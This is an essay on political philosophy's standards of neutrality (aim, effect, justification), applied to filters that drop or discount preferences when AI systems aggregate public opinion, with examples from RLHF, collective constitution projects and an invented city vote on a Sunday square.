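# Neutrality of Aim, Effect and Justification as Tests for Preference Filters

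## What a preference filter is, and why neutrality is asked of it

A preference filter is a rule that removes, corrects or gives less weight to some preferences before a procedure combines them into one collective decision. Philosophers and economists proposed such rules long before computers did the combining. The rules have become a practical concern because developers and public bodies now use AI systems to turn the opinions of thousands of people into a ranking, a recommendation or a way for a chatbot to behave. Many philosophers in the liberal tradition, which puts individual freedom first, hold that public power should be neutral between citizens' ideas of a good life. They disagree about whether neutrality applies to a decision's effects, its aims or the reasons that justify it, so a filter can meet one standard and fail another.

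### From many preferences to one decision

An aggregator is any procedure, run by people or software, that turns many preferences into one result, such as a show of hands or a spreadsheet that adds up ratings. The choice of procedure matters whenever people disagree, because two reasonable procedures can turn the same preferences into different decisions. Social choice theory, a field shared by mathematics and economics, studies what each procedure guarantees. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies that theory to AI systems whose actions affect many people at once. Its test cases include allocating kidneys and distributing a charity's food, where people disagree about who should come first but the system still has to act.

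Developers of language models already aggregate preferences, often without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for adjusting a model after its initial training, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give every answer a single score, and the developer then trains the language model towards answers that score well. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a single score cannot represent a disagreement between two raters that arises because their values differ. The method treats their conflict as error in measuring one shared judgement. Training then makes a trade-off between the two sets of values that nobody has stated.

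Public bodies have begun to use AI in a related role. Bowling Green, Kentucky, asked its residents how the area should develop over the next 25 years, as Tech Brew's *How a small Kentucky city used AI to help chart a course* (2025) reported. According to *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age*, a page by Jigsaw, the Google unit that ran the consultation with a local firm, nearly 8,000 people contributed 3,940 ideas and responded to them over a million times. AI turned this material into a public report. Officials who rely on the report see the residents' wishes in the form the software gave them, though the report is not itself a decision.

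### What a filter does to a preference

A filter can delete a preference, correct it, or give it less weight before the aggregator acts. For example, *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which the AI company Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The researchers deleted statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or offensive, irrelevant, or too garbled to understand. Where they could, they corrected a statement instead, turning "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence with the AI as its subject. They then kept the statements that did well in each of the two opinion groups they had found among the voters. As an alternative,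 they considered keeping every statement and giving those with broader support more weight during training.

Most of those deletions look harmless, since removing a duplicate loses nothing. Others required judgement. The researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything, although the participant who wrote it was presumably expressing a real wish about how such systems should behave. They also screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI. This screening defines the population before any filter is applied, but a person it excludes loses as much influence as one whose every answer the filter deletes.

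The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), distinguishes input filters from output filters. An input filter keeps certain preferences out of the count, and "preference filter" here always means a filter of this kind. An output filter counts every preference and then rules out certain results, as a constitutional right does when it forbids a law that most voters want. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes something close to an output filter. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers, and the company compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Where the two diverged, staff proposed changes to the document. The rankings had therefore shaped the proposals before internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others and set aside the rest "based on principle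 or feasibility".

Designers usually filter preferences on one of three grounds. The first is the preference's content. A filter may drop a wish to see a neighbour humiliated, or any wish about how other people should live. The second is how the person came to have the preference, for instance through false information or by giving up on something that always seemed out of reach. The third is how reliably the survey or rating form recorded it, since a rater who calls the same answer harmless on Monday and dangerous on Friday may have no settled view to count.

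Dropping unreliable answers can change the decision. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback and found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions instead of cancelling out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), however, warns that quality checks that reward agreement push out raters whose views diverge, which can silence a minority on subjective questions such as what counts as toxic.

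These positions are partly compatible. Ghafouri and colleagues want to test a rater against her own earlier answers, while *The Consensus Trap* objects to testing her against everybody else's. Still, a designer cannot tell from a flipped verdict alone whether the filter removed noise or somebody's opinion.

### Justice and the good life

A conception of the good is a person's view, religious or not, of what makes a life worth living. It need not be a worked-out doctrine. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, gave the examples of a scholar who prizes contemplation and a man who spends his evenings with beer and television and is satisfied that this is a good life.

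Perfectionism is the view that the state may promote ways of life because they are valuable and, as the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics' *Perfectionism* (2022) adds, discourage those that are worthless or bad. Contemporary perfectionists are generally more likely to want the state to subsidize opera than to pursue a religious doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that perfectionists believe some things are good in themselves, even if nobody desires them. This belief gives them a motive for filtering preferences, because if desire does not make a thing good, the mere fact that many people want something worthless gives a public body little reason to supply it.

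Defenders of state neutrality reject that use of public power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more sophisticated among them grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some lives are better than others, but deny that the state may act on the difference when reasonable citizens dispute it.

Defenders of neutrality, however, ask the state to be neutral only about questions of the good life, which concern what is worth doing with the freedom and resources that justice leaves to each person. They do not ask it to be neutral about justice itself, which concerns what citizens owe one another. Suppose some residents want the city to bar an ethnic minority from a park. A filter that deletes their demand raises no problem of neutrality, because it enforces something that every citizen owes to every other. A filter that discounts a wish for quiet in the park, on the ground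 that quiet people lead dull lives, does raise a problem of neutrality.

How strongly a person feels bound by a preference does not affect whether it counts as part of her conception of the good. A believer may regard a weekly day of rest as a duty and would be puzzled to hear it called a taste. For the purposes of neutrality, it is still part of her conception of the good, because the duty comes from her faith and she does not owe it to her fellow citizens.

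Critics doubt that anyone can draw this line without taking sides. Saying what citizens owe one another requires knowing something about what is good for people, and liberal answers rely on autonomy and equality, which not every citizen values. The usual reply, following John Rawls, is that justice needs only a thin account of the good, limited to things such as liberties and income that people can use whatever they believe. This reduces the problem but does not quite remove it, because someone who thinks modern societies overrate individual choice will not find the account very thin. Perfectionists object to neutrality itself. Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that some conceptions of the good are "worthless and demeaning" and that political action may curtail them. He also thought strict neutrality would endanger much of the culture people cherish, because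 valuable ways of life need public support to survive.

### The complaint of the discounted citizen

A citizen who loses an ordinary vote can tell herself that her preference counted as much as anyone's and that other people outnumbered her. She loses this consolation if somebody decided beforehand to exclude her preference or give it half weight. If they did so because they judged her way of life mistaken or backward, she can complain that a public decision took sides against it.

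Martha Nussbaum frames the complaint in terms of respect, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She concedes that we owe respect to persons and not to their doctrines. But she argues that a doctrine can be so deep a part of people's search for meaning that a government that denigrates it puts them at a disadvantage, "suggesting that they are less worthy than other citizens". Perfectionists answer that people can revise their beliefs. On their view, respecting people consists in appealing to their powers of reasoning, which officials do when they favour a sound ideal and tell citizens the reasons for it.

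The perfectionist answer seems to me-too-easy to borrow for a filter.

When a minister publicly defends an opera subsidy, her opponents can dispute her reasons. Nobody can do the same for a weight of 0.6 inside an aggregator unless the designer publishes both the weight and the grounds for it. Huang and colleagues described their moderation criteria and released their data, so others can at least begin to dispute their choices.

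The complaint is weaker when the preference is less central to the person. Nussbaum's argument concerns convictions that shape someone's sense of who she is. If a resident's mild liking for brass bands counts for less, she loses a little influence but hardly her standing as an equal. The complaint is also strongest against a public body, since philosophers ask neutrality of those who hold public power. It is less clear whether a private company owes the same, although OpenAI comes close to accepting a similar standard when it denies that any single institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

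Counting every preference can wrong people too. Goodin argues that a state which counts degrading preferences like any others has already disrespected the people they degrade, even if a constitutional right later blocks the worst result. He regards filtering as a fairly gentle form of interference because it disregards a demand without forcing anyone to live differently. If he is right, a designer who installs no filter must also justify that choice to the citizens whom other people's preferences target.

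### The Sunday square

An invented case shows how these complaints conflict. A city asks an AI system how to use its square on Sundays. The options are a market, a concert, and closing the square for rest. One hundred residents rate each option from 0 to 10, and the system adds up the points.

| Group | Residents | Market | Concert | Closed for rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | 45 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
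| Rest-day keepers | 35 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Musicians | 20 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| **Total points** | | **440** | **410** | **560** |

Closing the square wins with 560 points: 90 from the traders, 350 from the rest-day keepers and 120 from the musicians. Only 35 residents put it first, but they rate it at the top of the scale, and the musicians like it well enough.

The keepers' ratings are complicated because the 10 points each keeper gives to rest include 4 for her wish that other people rest too. The other 6 concern her own Sunday.

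None of the options violates anybody's rights, so the choice is mostly about the good life. It is also partly about justice, because the traders should have a fair chance to earn a living. Even a perfectionist might want the city to be neutral here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted principle, due to Steven Wall, that a state that promotes the good should still support ideals even-handedly when they cannot be rationally ranked. That may apply here, because it is hard to rank trade, music and rest with confidence.

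So far the system has filtered nothing. A trader may object that each keeper who assigns 4 points is judging how he should spend his Sunday. A keeper may answer that her tradition values a shared day of rest, and that resting alone beside a busy market is different and worse. If the system removes the 4 points, she can make the discounted citizen's complaint. If it keeps them, the trader can say that the city has counted his neighbours' view of the good life against his own. What would a neutral system do?

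## How Raz, Larmore, Kymlicka and Arneson define neutrality

Between 1986 and 1990, the philosophers Joseph Raz, Charles Larmore, Will Kymlicka and Richard Arneson each set out definitions of neutrality that later writers still use. Raz, who wanted to refute the doctrine of state neutrality, gave the most demanding definition. Larmore and Kymlicka, who wanted to defend the doctrine, gave much less demanding ones. Arneson examined whether the usual arguments for it work.

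### Equal help and hindrance

Raz defines neutrality in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he defends perfectionism. His model is a country that stays neutral in a war between others. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa 2010) quotes his primary sense, in which a person is neutral only if she could affect how the parties fare, helps or hinders them "to an equal degree", and does so because the effect is equal. Raz calls this principled neutrality. He also describes a weaker sense, by-product neutrality, which requires equal effects but allows any reason for acting.

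Suppose the city gives the square to the market one Sunday and closes it for rest the next. The council's neutrality is principled if it chose this arrangement because traders and rest-day keepers gain and lose equally under it. If the council chose it to suit the street cleaners and the equal effect is a coincidence, its neutrality is only a by-product. Raz concentrates on principled neutrality because he is criticising theories on which governments should seek equal effects.

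Neutrality of effect requires that a decision help or hinder rival conceptions of the good equally. By-product neutrality matches it closely. Principled neutrality also restricts the reason for the decision, so describing Raz's definition as purely about effects is slightly inaccurate.

Raz also distinguishes two things a state might have to keep equal. One is each person's chance of living by the ideal she already has. The other is the likelihood that she will adopt one ideal rather than another. A city could leave today's keepers able to rest on Sundays while their children, who grow up beside a lively market, lose interest in the custom. The city would then have protected the keepers' chances but influenced which ideal the next generation adopts. Raz assumes that defenders of neutrality want both kinds of equality, because they say little to suggest otherwise. The legal philosopher Wojciech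 Sadurski, whom Iwasa also discusses, replies that liberals need only the first kind and that the second would be an impossible burden.

Neutrality can also be narrow or comprehensive, depending on which kinds of help count. Narrow neutrality covers only activities and resources that the parties want because of their conflict, such as weapons in a war. Comprehensive neutrality covers everything that bears on the conflict. A country that sells food to one army can therefore be narrowly but not comprehensively neutral. In the dispute over the square, speaking time at the council hearing falls under narrow neutrality, because nobody would want it except to win. Comprehensive neutrality would also cover shop rents and the Sunday bus timetable. Raz thinks a state that claims to be neutral about the good life must be comprehensively neutral, because pursuing the good life involves every part of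 people's lives.

Neutrality in Raz's sense differs from fairness. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, in which two quarrelling children each ask their father for support. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or gives both children the same help. The father has been neutral in either case, but the younger child can reasonably complain. Leslie Green, another philosopher whom Iwasa quotes, observes that John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin sometimes seem to mean little more by neutrality than impartiality or fairness. If Green is right, Raz and the liberals he criticizes were using one word for two ideas. Raz also argues that no state can be neutral in his stricter sense, partly because people can measure help and hindrance from different baselines.

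### A limit on reasons

Larmore's *Patterns of Moral Complexity* appeared in 1987, a year after Raz's book. Lehning (1990), in *Liberalism and Capabilities*, calls Larmore's book the most elaborate defence of political neutrality then available. Larmore observes that reasonable people disagree about the good life and will continue to disagree, so he wants political terms that they can all accept without giving up their convictions.

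In the passage that Lehning quotes, Larmore holds that the state should not seek to promote a conception of the good life "because of its presumed intrinsic superiority". A decision is neutral if the state can justify it without relying on any such claim. Larmore calls this neutrality of procedure and contrasts it with neutrality of outcome, which he does not require. The council meets this standard if it closes the square because Sunday noise keeps hospital patients awake, even though the traders lose their market, but not if it does so because rest is a higher calling than commerce.

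The limit applies only to the state, not to private life. A keeper may believe that trading on Sunday degrades people and may tell the traders so. Larmore rejects expressivism, his name for the view that the political order should mirror our deepest personal commitments. He bases the limit on equal respect, which he thinks we owe others because they can work out their own conception of the good.

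Larmore's sentence combines an aim and a reason. It forbids the state to seek to promote a way of life on the ground that it is superior. A state that promotes a religion for some other reason, such as public order, does not violate this rule. Readers who regard any official favour to a religion as a breach of neutrality will find this too permissive.

Larmore also wants the defence of neutrality to be neutral. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* describes his criticism of John Stuart Mill on this point. Mill's principle about when law may interfere with people is neutral between ways of life, but he defends it by appealing to the value of individuality, and many people do not share his enthusiasm for it. The designer of a preference filter could easily make the same mistake. A rule that counts only what people want for themselves may look even-handed, but if the designer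 defends it by saying that independent people live best, she has relied on a conception of the good.

Peter de Marneffe, whose distinction Lehning adopts, separates constitutional neutrality, which requires a neutral justification for the system of laws as a whole, from legislative neutrality, which requires one for every law. By analogy, someone might be able to defend an aggregator as a whole but not one odd rule inside it. Citizens whose preferences are discounted usually object to a particular rule, so legislative neutrality seems the better guide to filters.

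### Kymlicka, Raz and what Rawls meant

Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, answers critics who say that the liberal state favours individualistic ways of life because it ignores the social side of people's good. He identifies three versions of this criticism and argues that each misinterprets liberal theory. His defence depends on distinguishing consequential from justificatory neutrality. Consequential neutrality requires government action to help or hinder different ways of life equally. Justificatory neutrality allows unequal results but does not let the state justify a policy by ranking ways of life. Kymlicka argues that Rawls holds the justificatory view and that Raz wrongly attributes the consequential one to him.

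Raz knew the distinction, since *The Morality of Freedom* has separate chapters on "Neutral Political Concern" and "The Exclusion of Ideals". The second is about the doctrine that governments may not act on ideals of the good life, which is close to justificatory neutrality. The dispute is therefore over which doctrine Rawls holds.

Kymlicka bases his case on two of Rawls's commitments. The first is to civil liberties. When people are free to speak and associate, ways of life compete for followers, and some attract many while others die out. Rawls protects these liberties even though a government that wanted every way of life to do equally well would have to restrain this competition or compensate the losers.

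His second piece of evidence concerns fair shares. Rawls measures people's shares in primary goods, the all-purpose things in his thin account of the good. He does not give a person more because her plan is expensive. If two residents have equal incomes, one who wants to walk in the hills will get much further with her plan than one who wants to stage operas. Rawls expects the opera lover to adjust her aims to her fair share. Lehning explains that this is because citizens can take responsibility for their ends, which affects how we should assess their claims.

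The argument from fair shares is the stronger of the two. Raz defines neutrality by what an agent does to help or hinder, so he could reply that a state which only permits competition has not itself helped the winner. He could not say the same about income, because the state's own rules of distribution leave the opera lover with a poorer chance of living as she wishes, a result Rawls recognizes and considers just.

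Other texts support the same reading. In *Justice As Fairness* (1985), published a year before Raz's book, Rawls argues that no general moral conception can serve as the publicly recognized basis of justice in a modern democracy. This limits the grounds on which citizens may base their institutions, without guaranteeing how each way of life will fare. Critics, including Michael Sandel, have read him similarly. In a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, also titled *Political Liberalism*, Sandel describes liberals of this kind as agreeing that principles of justice should not be justified by appeal to any particular conception of the good life.

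Still, Raz's reading of Rawls is understandable, since even Lehning, who is sympathetic to Rawls, concludes that Rawls satisfies what Raz calls the comprehensive principle of neutrality. Under this principle, the government's first priority is to give everyone an equal ability to pursue any ideal of the good. Lehning relies on a passage in which Rawls says that the state should secure equal opportunity to advance any permissible conception. But "permissible" excludes conceptions that conflict with justice, and Lehning himself considers an equal prospect of success too strong a demand and settles for a reasonable opportunity.

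Kymlicka therefore seems right about Rawls. Raz came close to agreeing in a 2006 interview that Iwasa quotes, though he meant it as a criticism. He said that neutrality, for Rawls, means ignoring information about how political action affects people's chances of a good life, and that ignoring it is unlikely to produce an equal impact. Even if Kymlicka is right about Rawls, it doesn't follow that justificatory neutrality is enough. Iwasa, who sides with Raz, calls Rawls's and Dworkin's notions "no more than rhetoric".

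### Rawls's own list

In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) wanted to clear up misunderstandings of his claim that justice comes before ideas of the good and limits which of them people may pursue. He was reluctant to use the word "neutrality" for his own view, but he distinguished three senses of it and repeated them in *Political Liberalism* (1993).

Procedural neutrality, in Rawls's sense, means that one can justify a procedure without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality and consistency. Rawls says that his own theory is not procedurally neutral, because its principles of justice have moral content. Readers familiar with Larmore may misread this, because Larmore's neutral procedure excludes claims that one way of life is superior but allows other kinds of moral reasons.

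Neutrality of aim is the sense of neutrality that Rawls accepts. The state must not do anything intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine, his term for a religious, philosophical or moral outlook that covers much of life. He also includes equal opportunity to advance any permissible conception of the good, so a council that had no wish to favour anyone could still violate neutrality of aim by failing to give citizens this opportunity.

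Neutrality of effect or influence would forbid the state to make people more likely to adopt one conception of the good than another, unless it took steps to cancel the difference. This is close to Raz's second kind of equality, and Lehning notes that Rawls drew on Raz's formulations. Rawls abandons this kind of neutrality as impracticable, which Raz could hardly have taken into account in 1986.

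Rawls's limit on reasons is in his account of public reason. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) asks judges, officials and candidates for office to give reasons that they could reasonably offer to other free and equal citizens, and not to rely on a comprehensive doctrine alone. This comes close to neutrality of justification, but it covers only constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. A city's decision about how to use its square on Sundays probably falls outside it, unless the decision threatens something like religious liberty. Larmore's sentence about the state is not limited in this way.

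### Separating the aim from the reason

Arneson (1990), in *Neutrality and Utility*, begins with religious toleration, writing that a tolerant state does not pursue policies aimed at favouring one sect over another. He then examines arguments by Larmore, Rawls and others for a more general neutrality between ways of life, distinguishing a policy's aim, justification and effects. He returned to the subject in *Liberal neutrality on the good: An autopsy* (2003).

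Arneson's three requirements correspond closely to neutrality of effect, neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification. Neutrality of effect concerns whether state action in fact promotes one conception of the good over another, and neutrality of aim concerns whether the state is trying to do so. Neutrality of justification rules out justifying state action by the supposed superiority of a way of life. Patten points out in *Liberal Neutrality* that Arneson used the word "procedure" for roughly this last idea in 1990.

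Patten distinguishes aim from justification most clearly. A policy's aim is the state of affairs it is supposed to bring about. Its justification is the fundamental reason for adopting it, which may or may not be that this state of affairs is good in itself. The state violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make a particular conception of the good more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for the policy involves a judgement about that conception's value.

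The council's aim in closing the square might be to get more people to keep a day of rest. Its reason for that aim might be that rest is holy, or that tired workers have accidents. Larmore's single sentence does not lead us to consider the aim and the reason separately, and neither of Kymlicka's two terms refers specifically to aims.

Even after this division, "justification" can mean either the reason on which the state acted or a reason that somebody could offer for the same policy. Larmore asks whether the state can justify its decision without claiming that one way of life is superior. Patten defines a breach by the state's fundamental reason for adopting the policy, but elsewhere allows policies that appropriate reasons "could" support. A council that closed the square out of piety, but could have defended the closure by pointing to the noise, fails the first test and passes the second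 if the tests are actual reasons and possible reasons respectively. This ambiguity is also a practical problem for filters, because their designers often write their explanations afterwards.

### The terms side by side

| Author | Effect | Aim | Justification | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raz (1986) | By-product neutrality | No separate term | Exclusion of ideals | Principled neutrality adds a condition about reasons to equal effect |
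| Larmore (1987) | Neutrality of outcome, which he does not require | Part of his definition | Neutrality of procedure | Promoting a way of life is a breach only if the ground is its superiority |
| Kymlicka (1989) | Consequential neutrality | No separate term | Justificatory neutrality | His second term covers some questions about aims |
| Arneson (1990, 2003) | Neutrality of effect | Neutrality of aim | "Procedure" in 1990, later "justification" | The earlier word suggests Rawls's stricter procedural neutrality |
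| Rawls (1988, 1993) | Neutrality of effect or influence | Neutrality of aim | Nearest equivalent is public reason | His aim includes equal opportunity, and public reason covers only fundamental questions |

Tahzib (2019), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, treats the three requirements as parts of neutrality rather than rivals, arguing that neutrality has consequential, justificatory and intentional dimensions. On a view like this, the city could do well in one respect and badly in another, and somebody would have to decide how much each matters.

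Arneson's division helps explain why defenders and critics of neutrality often discuss different things. A critic shows that liberal institutions make some ways of life harder to sustain, and a defender answers that nobody adopted those institutions out of a belief that one way of life is better than another. Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, complains that most political philosophers seem to know whether they are for or against neutrality, despite "considerable confusion" about what it is. He finds the term applied to other things too, including the proper functions of the state and its refusal to enforce moral character.

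The same thing could happen at the council hearing. A trader could truthfully say that the closure has cost him his Sunday income and made his way of life harder, and the council could truthfully reply that it wanted to reduce noise and never passed judgement on trade.

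## Neutrality of effect and the case that it is impossible

The trader's complaint at the hearing was about effects. Under neutrality of effect, such a complaint is decisive, and in some cases most people would agree. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, describes a government that grants subsidies and exemptions to Christianity but to no other religion or worldview. Christianity will then do much better than its rivals, and few people would call the government neutral, even if it had respectable reasons.

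Almost everyone who writes about neutrality rejects neutrality of effect, as Tahzib reports, usually in a few lines. These quick rejections mix several arguments with different conclusions: that no state can affect all ways of life equally, that "equal effect" has no fixed meaning, or that a liberal should not want equal effects even if they were possible. The differences matter in practice because a city can try to come close to a standard it cannot fully meet, but only if the standard has a definite meaning.

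### Rawls on effects that nobody can cancel

Rawls's argument is mainly about adherents. He thinks state action is bound to influence which comprehensive doctrines last and gain followers. In a passage that Tahzib quotes, he adds that it is futile to try to counteract this influence, or even to find out how deep it goes. We have to accept "the facts of commonsense political sociology". Set out in full, the argument looks like this:

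1. A state is neutral in effect only if its laws and policies, taken together, help or hinder every permissible conception of the good equally.
2. Any set of laws will help some conceptions more than others.
3. No further policy can cancel the difference.
4. Officials cannot measure the difference well enough to try.
5. So no state can be neutral in effect, and it is pointless to aim at it.

The version of the argument that Tahzib finds in most of the literature moves too quickly from the unequal effects of every law to the conclusion that neutrality of effect is impossible. On Patten's definition, a policy that makes one conception of the good more successful breaches neutrality of effect only if the state fails to adopt offsetting policies that change the success of rival conceptions to the same degree. If one law takes away the traders' Sundays and another lowers their rents, the two together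 might leave them where they were. The case for impossibility therefore depends on whether such offsets work.

It also matters whether one judges laws singly or together. Robert Goodin and Andrew Reeve, whom Tahzib lists among the very few exceptions to the general rejection, raise this issue in the title of their essay, *Do Neutral Institutions Add Up to a Neutral State?* Many small policies, each nearly harmless to the keepers, could together leave them no quiet place in town, or several lopsided policies could balance one another. An argument about individual laws can't rule out the second possibility.

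Whether offsets work depends on what counts as success. Patten, adapting Raz, distinguishes popularity (how many adherents a conception has) from realizability (how easily people can live by it). To keep Sunday rest as popular as it would otherwise have been, the council would have to know what the keepers' children will believe in thirty years, with and without a market, and then find a policy that exactly offset the difference. People change their convictions because they marry, move house or meet someone persuasive, and no council could track all of that. Realizability is easier to preserve, because the council can find out how much Sunday income the traders lost and whether the keepers have another quiet place within walking distance. It could then open a side street to stalls and get the balance roughly right.

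Even if nobody can measure a law's effects, they may happen to be equal, and the law would then meet Raz's standard of by-product neutrality without anyone knowing it. Principled neutrality, however, requires officials to choose the law because its effects are equal, which they can't do if they don't know what the effects are. Patten's account is slightly less demanding because a policy is assessed by the effects one could expect of it, so relying on a careful forecast that turns out wrong is not a breach. But there are hardly any careful forecasts of what a population will believe a generation from now.

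Rawls calls neutrality of effect "impracticable", which seems about right. His argument is very strong against requiring ways of life to be equally popular over the long run. But if the requirement is that people find it roughly equally easy to live as they already want to, his argument shows only that this is hard to achieve.

### Liberal rights have unequal effects too

Kymlicka used the unequal effects of civil liberties and fair shares as evidence of what Rawls meant by neutrality. He and Arneson, whose reasoning Patten follows, also argue against neutrality of effect itself.

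A liberal state has to protect the basic liberties and secure fair shares, and doing so helps some ways of life more than others. Liberals also hold that the state owes the losers no special compensation. They therefore cannot accept a general duty to equalize effects, because it would require the state either to compensate the losers or to cut back the liberties and shares that put them at a disadvantage.

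The argument is valid, but its conclusion is about what liberals can consistently want, not what a state can do. If anything, it assumes that a state could do a good deal about unequal effects, since there would be little point in denying that compensation is due if nobody could ever provide it. A government with no commitment to freedom could, for example, forbid members of a dwindling sect to leave, which would be oppressive but might well keep the sect going.

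An opponent will probably attack the claim that the losers are owed nothing. The opera lover can adjust her plans to her income, but a keeper of a fading tradition may feel that her loss is different. Liberals have a good answer if she wants the tradition to keep its members, because the state could guarantee that only by interfering with people who would rather leave. Their answer is weaker if she wants a quiet place to rest, since providing one doesn't force anyone to stay.

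On this argument, liberals cannot have an overriding duty to equalize effects, but they may still have a weaker reason to reduce inequalities of effect where liberty and fair shares permit. Patten doubts that liberals recognize any general duty concerning effects. Tahzib wants to keep some concern with effects because otherwise we would have no grounds for calling a state non-neutral when its laws together bring the whole public culture into line with one worldview.

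### Uruguay's choice

Raz's argument about baselines would still stand even if officials could measure every effect and cancel any they liked, and liberals had no objection. To help someone is to leave her better off than she would otherwise have been, so to say whom a decision helped or hindered, we need a baseline, the situation with which we compare it.

Raz illustrates the difficulty with a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Uruguay had no commercial or other relations with either country, though it could have established them. Suppose it could have supplied a commodity that was useful to both but plentiful in one and scarce in the other. The question is whether Uruguay was neutral if it sent nothing.

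Suppose the commodity is fuel, which only Somalia lacks, and one shipment would add 10 points to Somalia's fighting strength but only 1 to Ethiopia's.

| Uruguay's choice | Compared with sending nothing | Compared with sending a shipment to each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to either | Somalia 0, Ethiopia 0 | Somalia −10, Ethiopia −1 |
| A shipment to each | Somalia +10, Ethiopia +1 | Somalia 0, Ethiopia 0 |
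| A shipment to Somalia only | Somalia +10, Ethiopia 0 | Somalia 0, Ethiopia −1 |

Sending nothing is neutral by the first comparison and biased by the second. Sending fuel to both reverses these results. Raz observes that neutrality is concerned only with helping and hindering. Whether Uruguay is neutral therefore depends largely on whether it hinders Somalia by not helping it. If it does, Uruguay would have to start supplying Somalia to be neutral. But on the common understanding of neutrality, a country breaks its neutrality if it starts sending militarily useful goods to one side after the fighting has begun.

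Iwasa concludes that helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral, and that neutrality is therefore impossible. The Uruguay case seems to show less than that. In the ordinary sense of the word, Uruguay should fairly clearly stay out to be neutral. But this judgment treats a lack of trade as normal, and we would need a reason to apply that convention to other conflicts.

Montefiore's example of a father whose two children are quarrelling raises a similar problem. The older child wins whether the father stays out of the quarrel or helps both children equally. He has favoured nobody compared with the quarrel as he found it, but he has let the younger child down compared with an even contest. Raz adds that in some such circumstances there is not even a provisional reason to be neutral. A sensible father would probably ask what the children are quarrelling about, which is a separate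 question from how much he affects each child.

Sadurski thinks Uruguay can remain neutral. The two warring countries began fighting with rational expectations about their military resources, including their foreign allies and suppliers. If neither had any reason to count on Uruguayan fuel, Uruguay does not hinder Somalia by withholding it. Iwasa replies that people in the same circumstances can form different rational expectations, depending on what they assume. This is true but does little to weaken Sadurski's argument, since it is very unlikely that either side's plans relied on Uruguay.

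Sadurski's reply is weaker when applied to a city than to Uruguay, because a city largely creates its residents' expectations, while Uruguay did nothing to create those of the two armies. Traders who have had a Sunday market for thirty years expect to keep it, and people who keep Sunday as a day of rest have learned not to expect quiet. If the council measured help and hindrance by what people reasonably expect, it would favour whichever group earlier councils had favoured.

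### Choosing a baseline inside a state

Iwasa presents the general form of the argument as Raz's own. It has three premises: whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline; different baselines that lead to conflicting judgements are always available; and there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to the others. It follows that we can never have rational grounds for calling an act neutral. The third premise most needs examination, because having several baselines would not prevent us from judging neutrality if one of them were plainly the best.

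Equality is an obvious baseline. Tahzib considers a United Kingdom that is 60% Christian, 25% atheist, 5% Muslim and 2% Hindu. If the baseline is an equal number of adherents, the state should apparently try to even out these figures, so that there are fewer Christians and more Hindus, which hardly anyone wants. He adds that equality of something else, such as resources, might work better, so choosing a baseline also involves choosing what to equalize.

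A state could instead try to preserve the current shares, which have the advantage that it can look them up. But earlier governments may have produced those shares by persecuting one church and endowing another, and a policy that preserved them would continue that favouritism in the name of neutrality.

Taking no action seems a more modest baseline, and it at least made sense for Uruguay, but it is much less clear what it means for a state. The city owns the square, and somebody has to decide who may put up a stall there and who clears the rubbish. If the council made no rule, the square would go to whoever arrived first, which suits traders better than people who want silence. The defaults of an aggregator raise the same problem in software. Iwasa adds that a state that cut its duties to a minimum would be siding with libertarians against everyone who wants government to do more.

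The ratings from the invented vote on the Sunday square show how much depends on the choice. If we take a resident's rating of an outcome as a rough measure of how well she fares under it, then closing the square every Sunday has these effects:

| Baseline | Each trader | Each keeper | Each musician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market every Sunday | −6 | +10 | +2 |
| Concert every Sunday | −2 | +8 | −2 |
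| Closed every Sunday | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The three uses in rotation | −2.7 | +6 | 0 |

The closure is the same and the arithmetic is correct in every row, but the comparison differs. If the square has always been a market, no other use can affect the three groups equally. The market is the traders' favourite use and the keepers' least favourite, so any change makes the traders worse off and the keepers better off. A council that measured effects from current policy would in practice give the traders a veto, unless it compensated them elsewhere.

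The rotation baseline is more appealing than the others because it reflects the idea that fairness gives each group an equal claim on the square. That suggests taking the baseline from a theory of justice. Tahzib considers basing it on equality of opportunity or fair opportunity for self-determination, but worries that this would make neutrality redundant, because the value in the baseline would then supply all the moral justification. *Neutrality, Political* similarly argues that whether the principle of neutrality as a whole calls for neutral reasons or equal impact must depend on the deeper values that people use to justify it.

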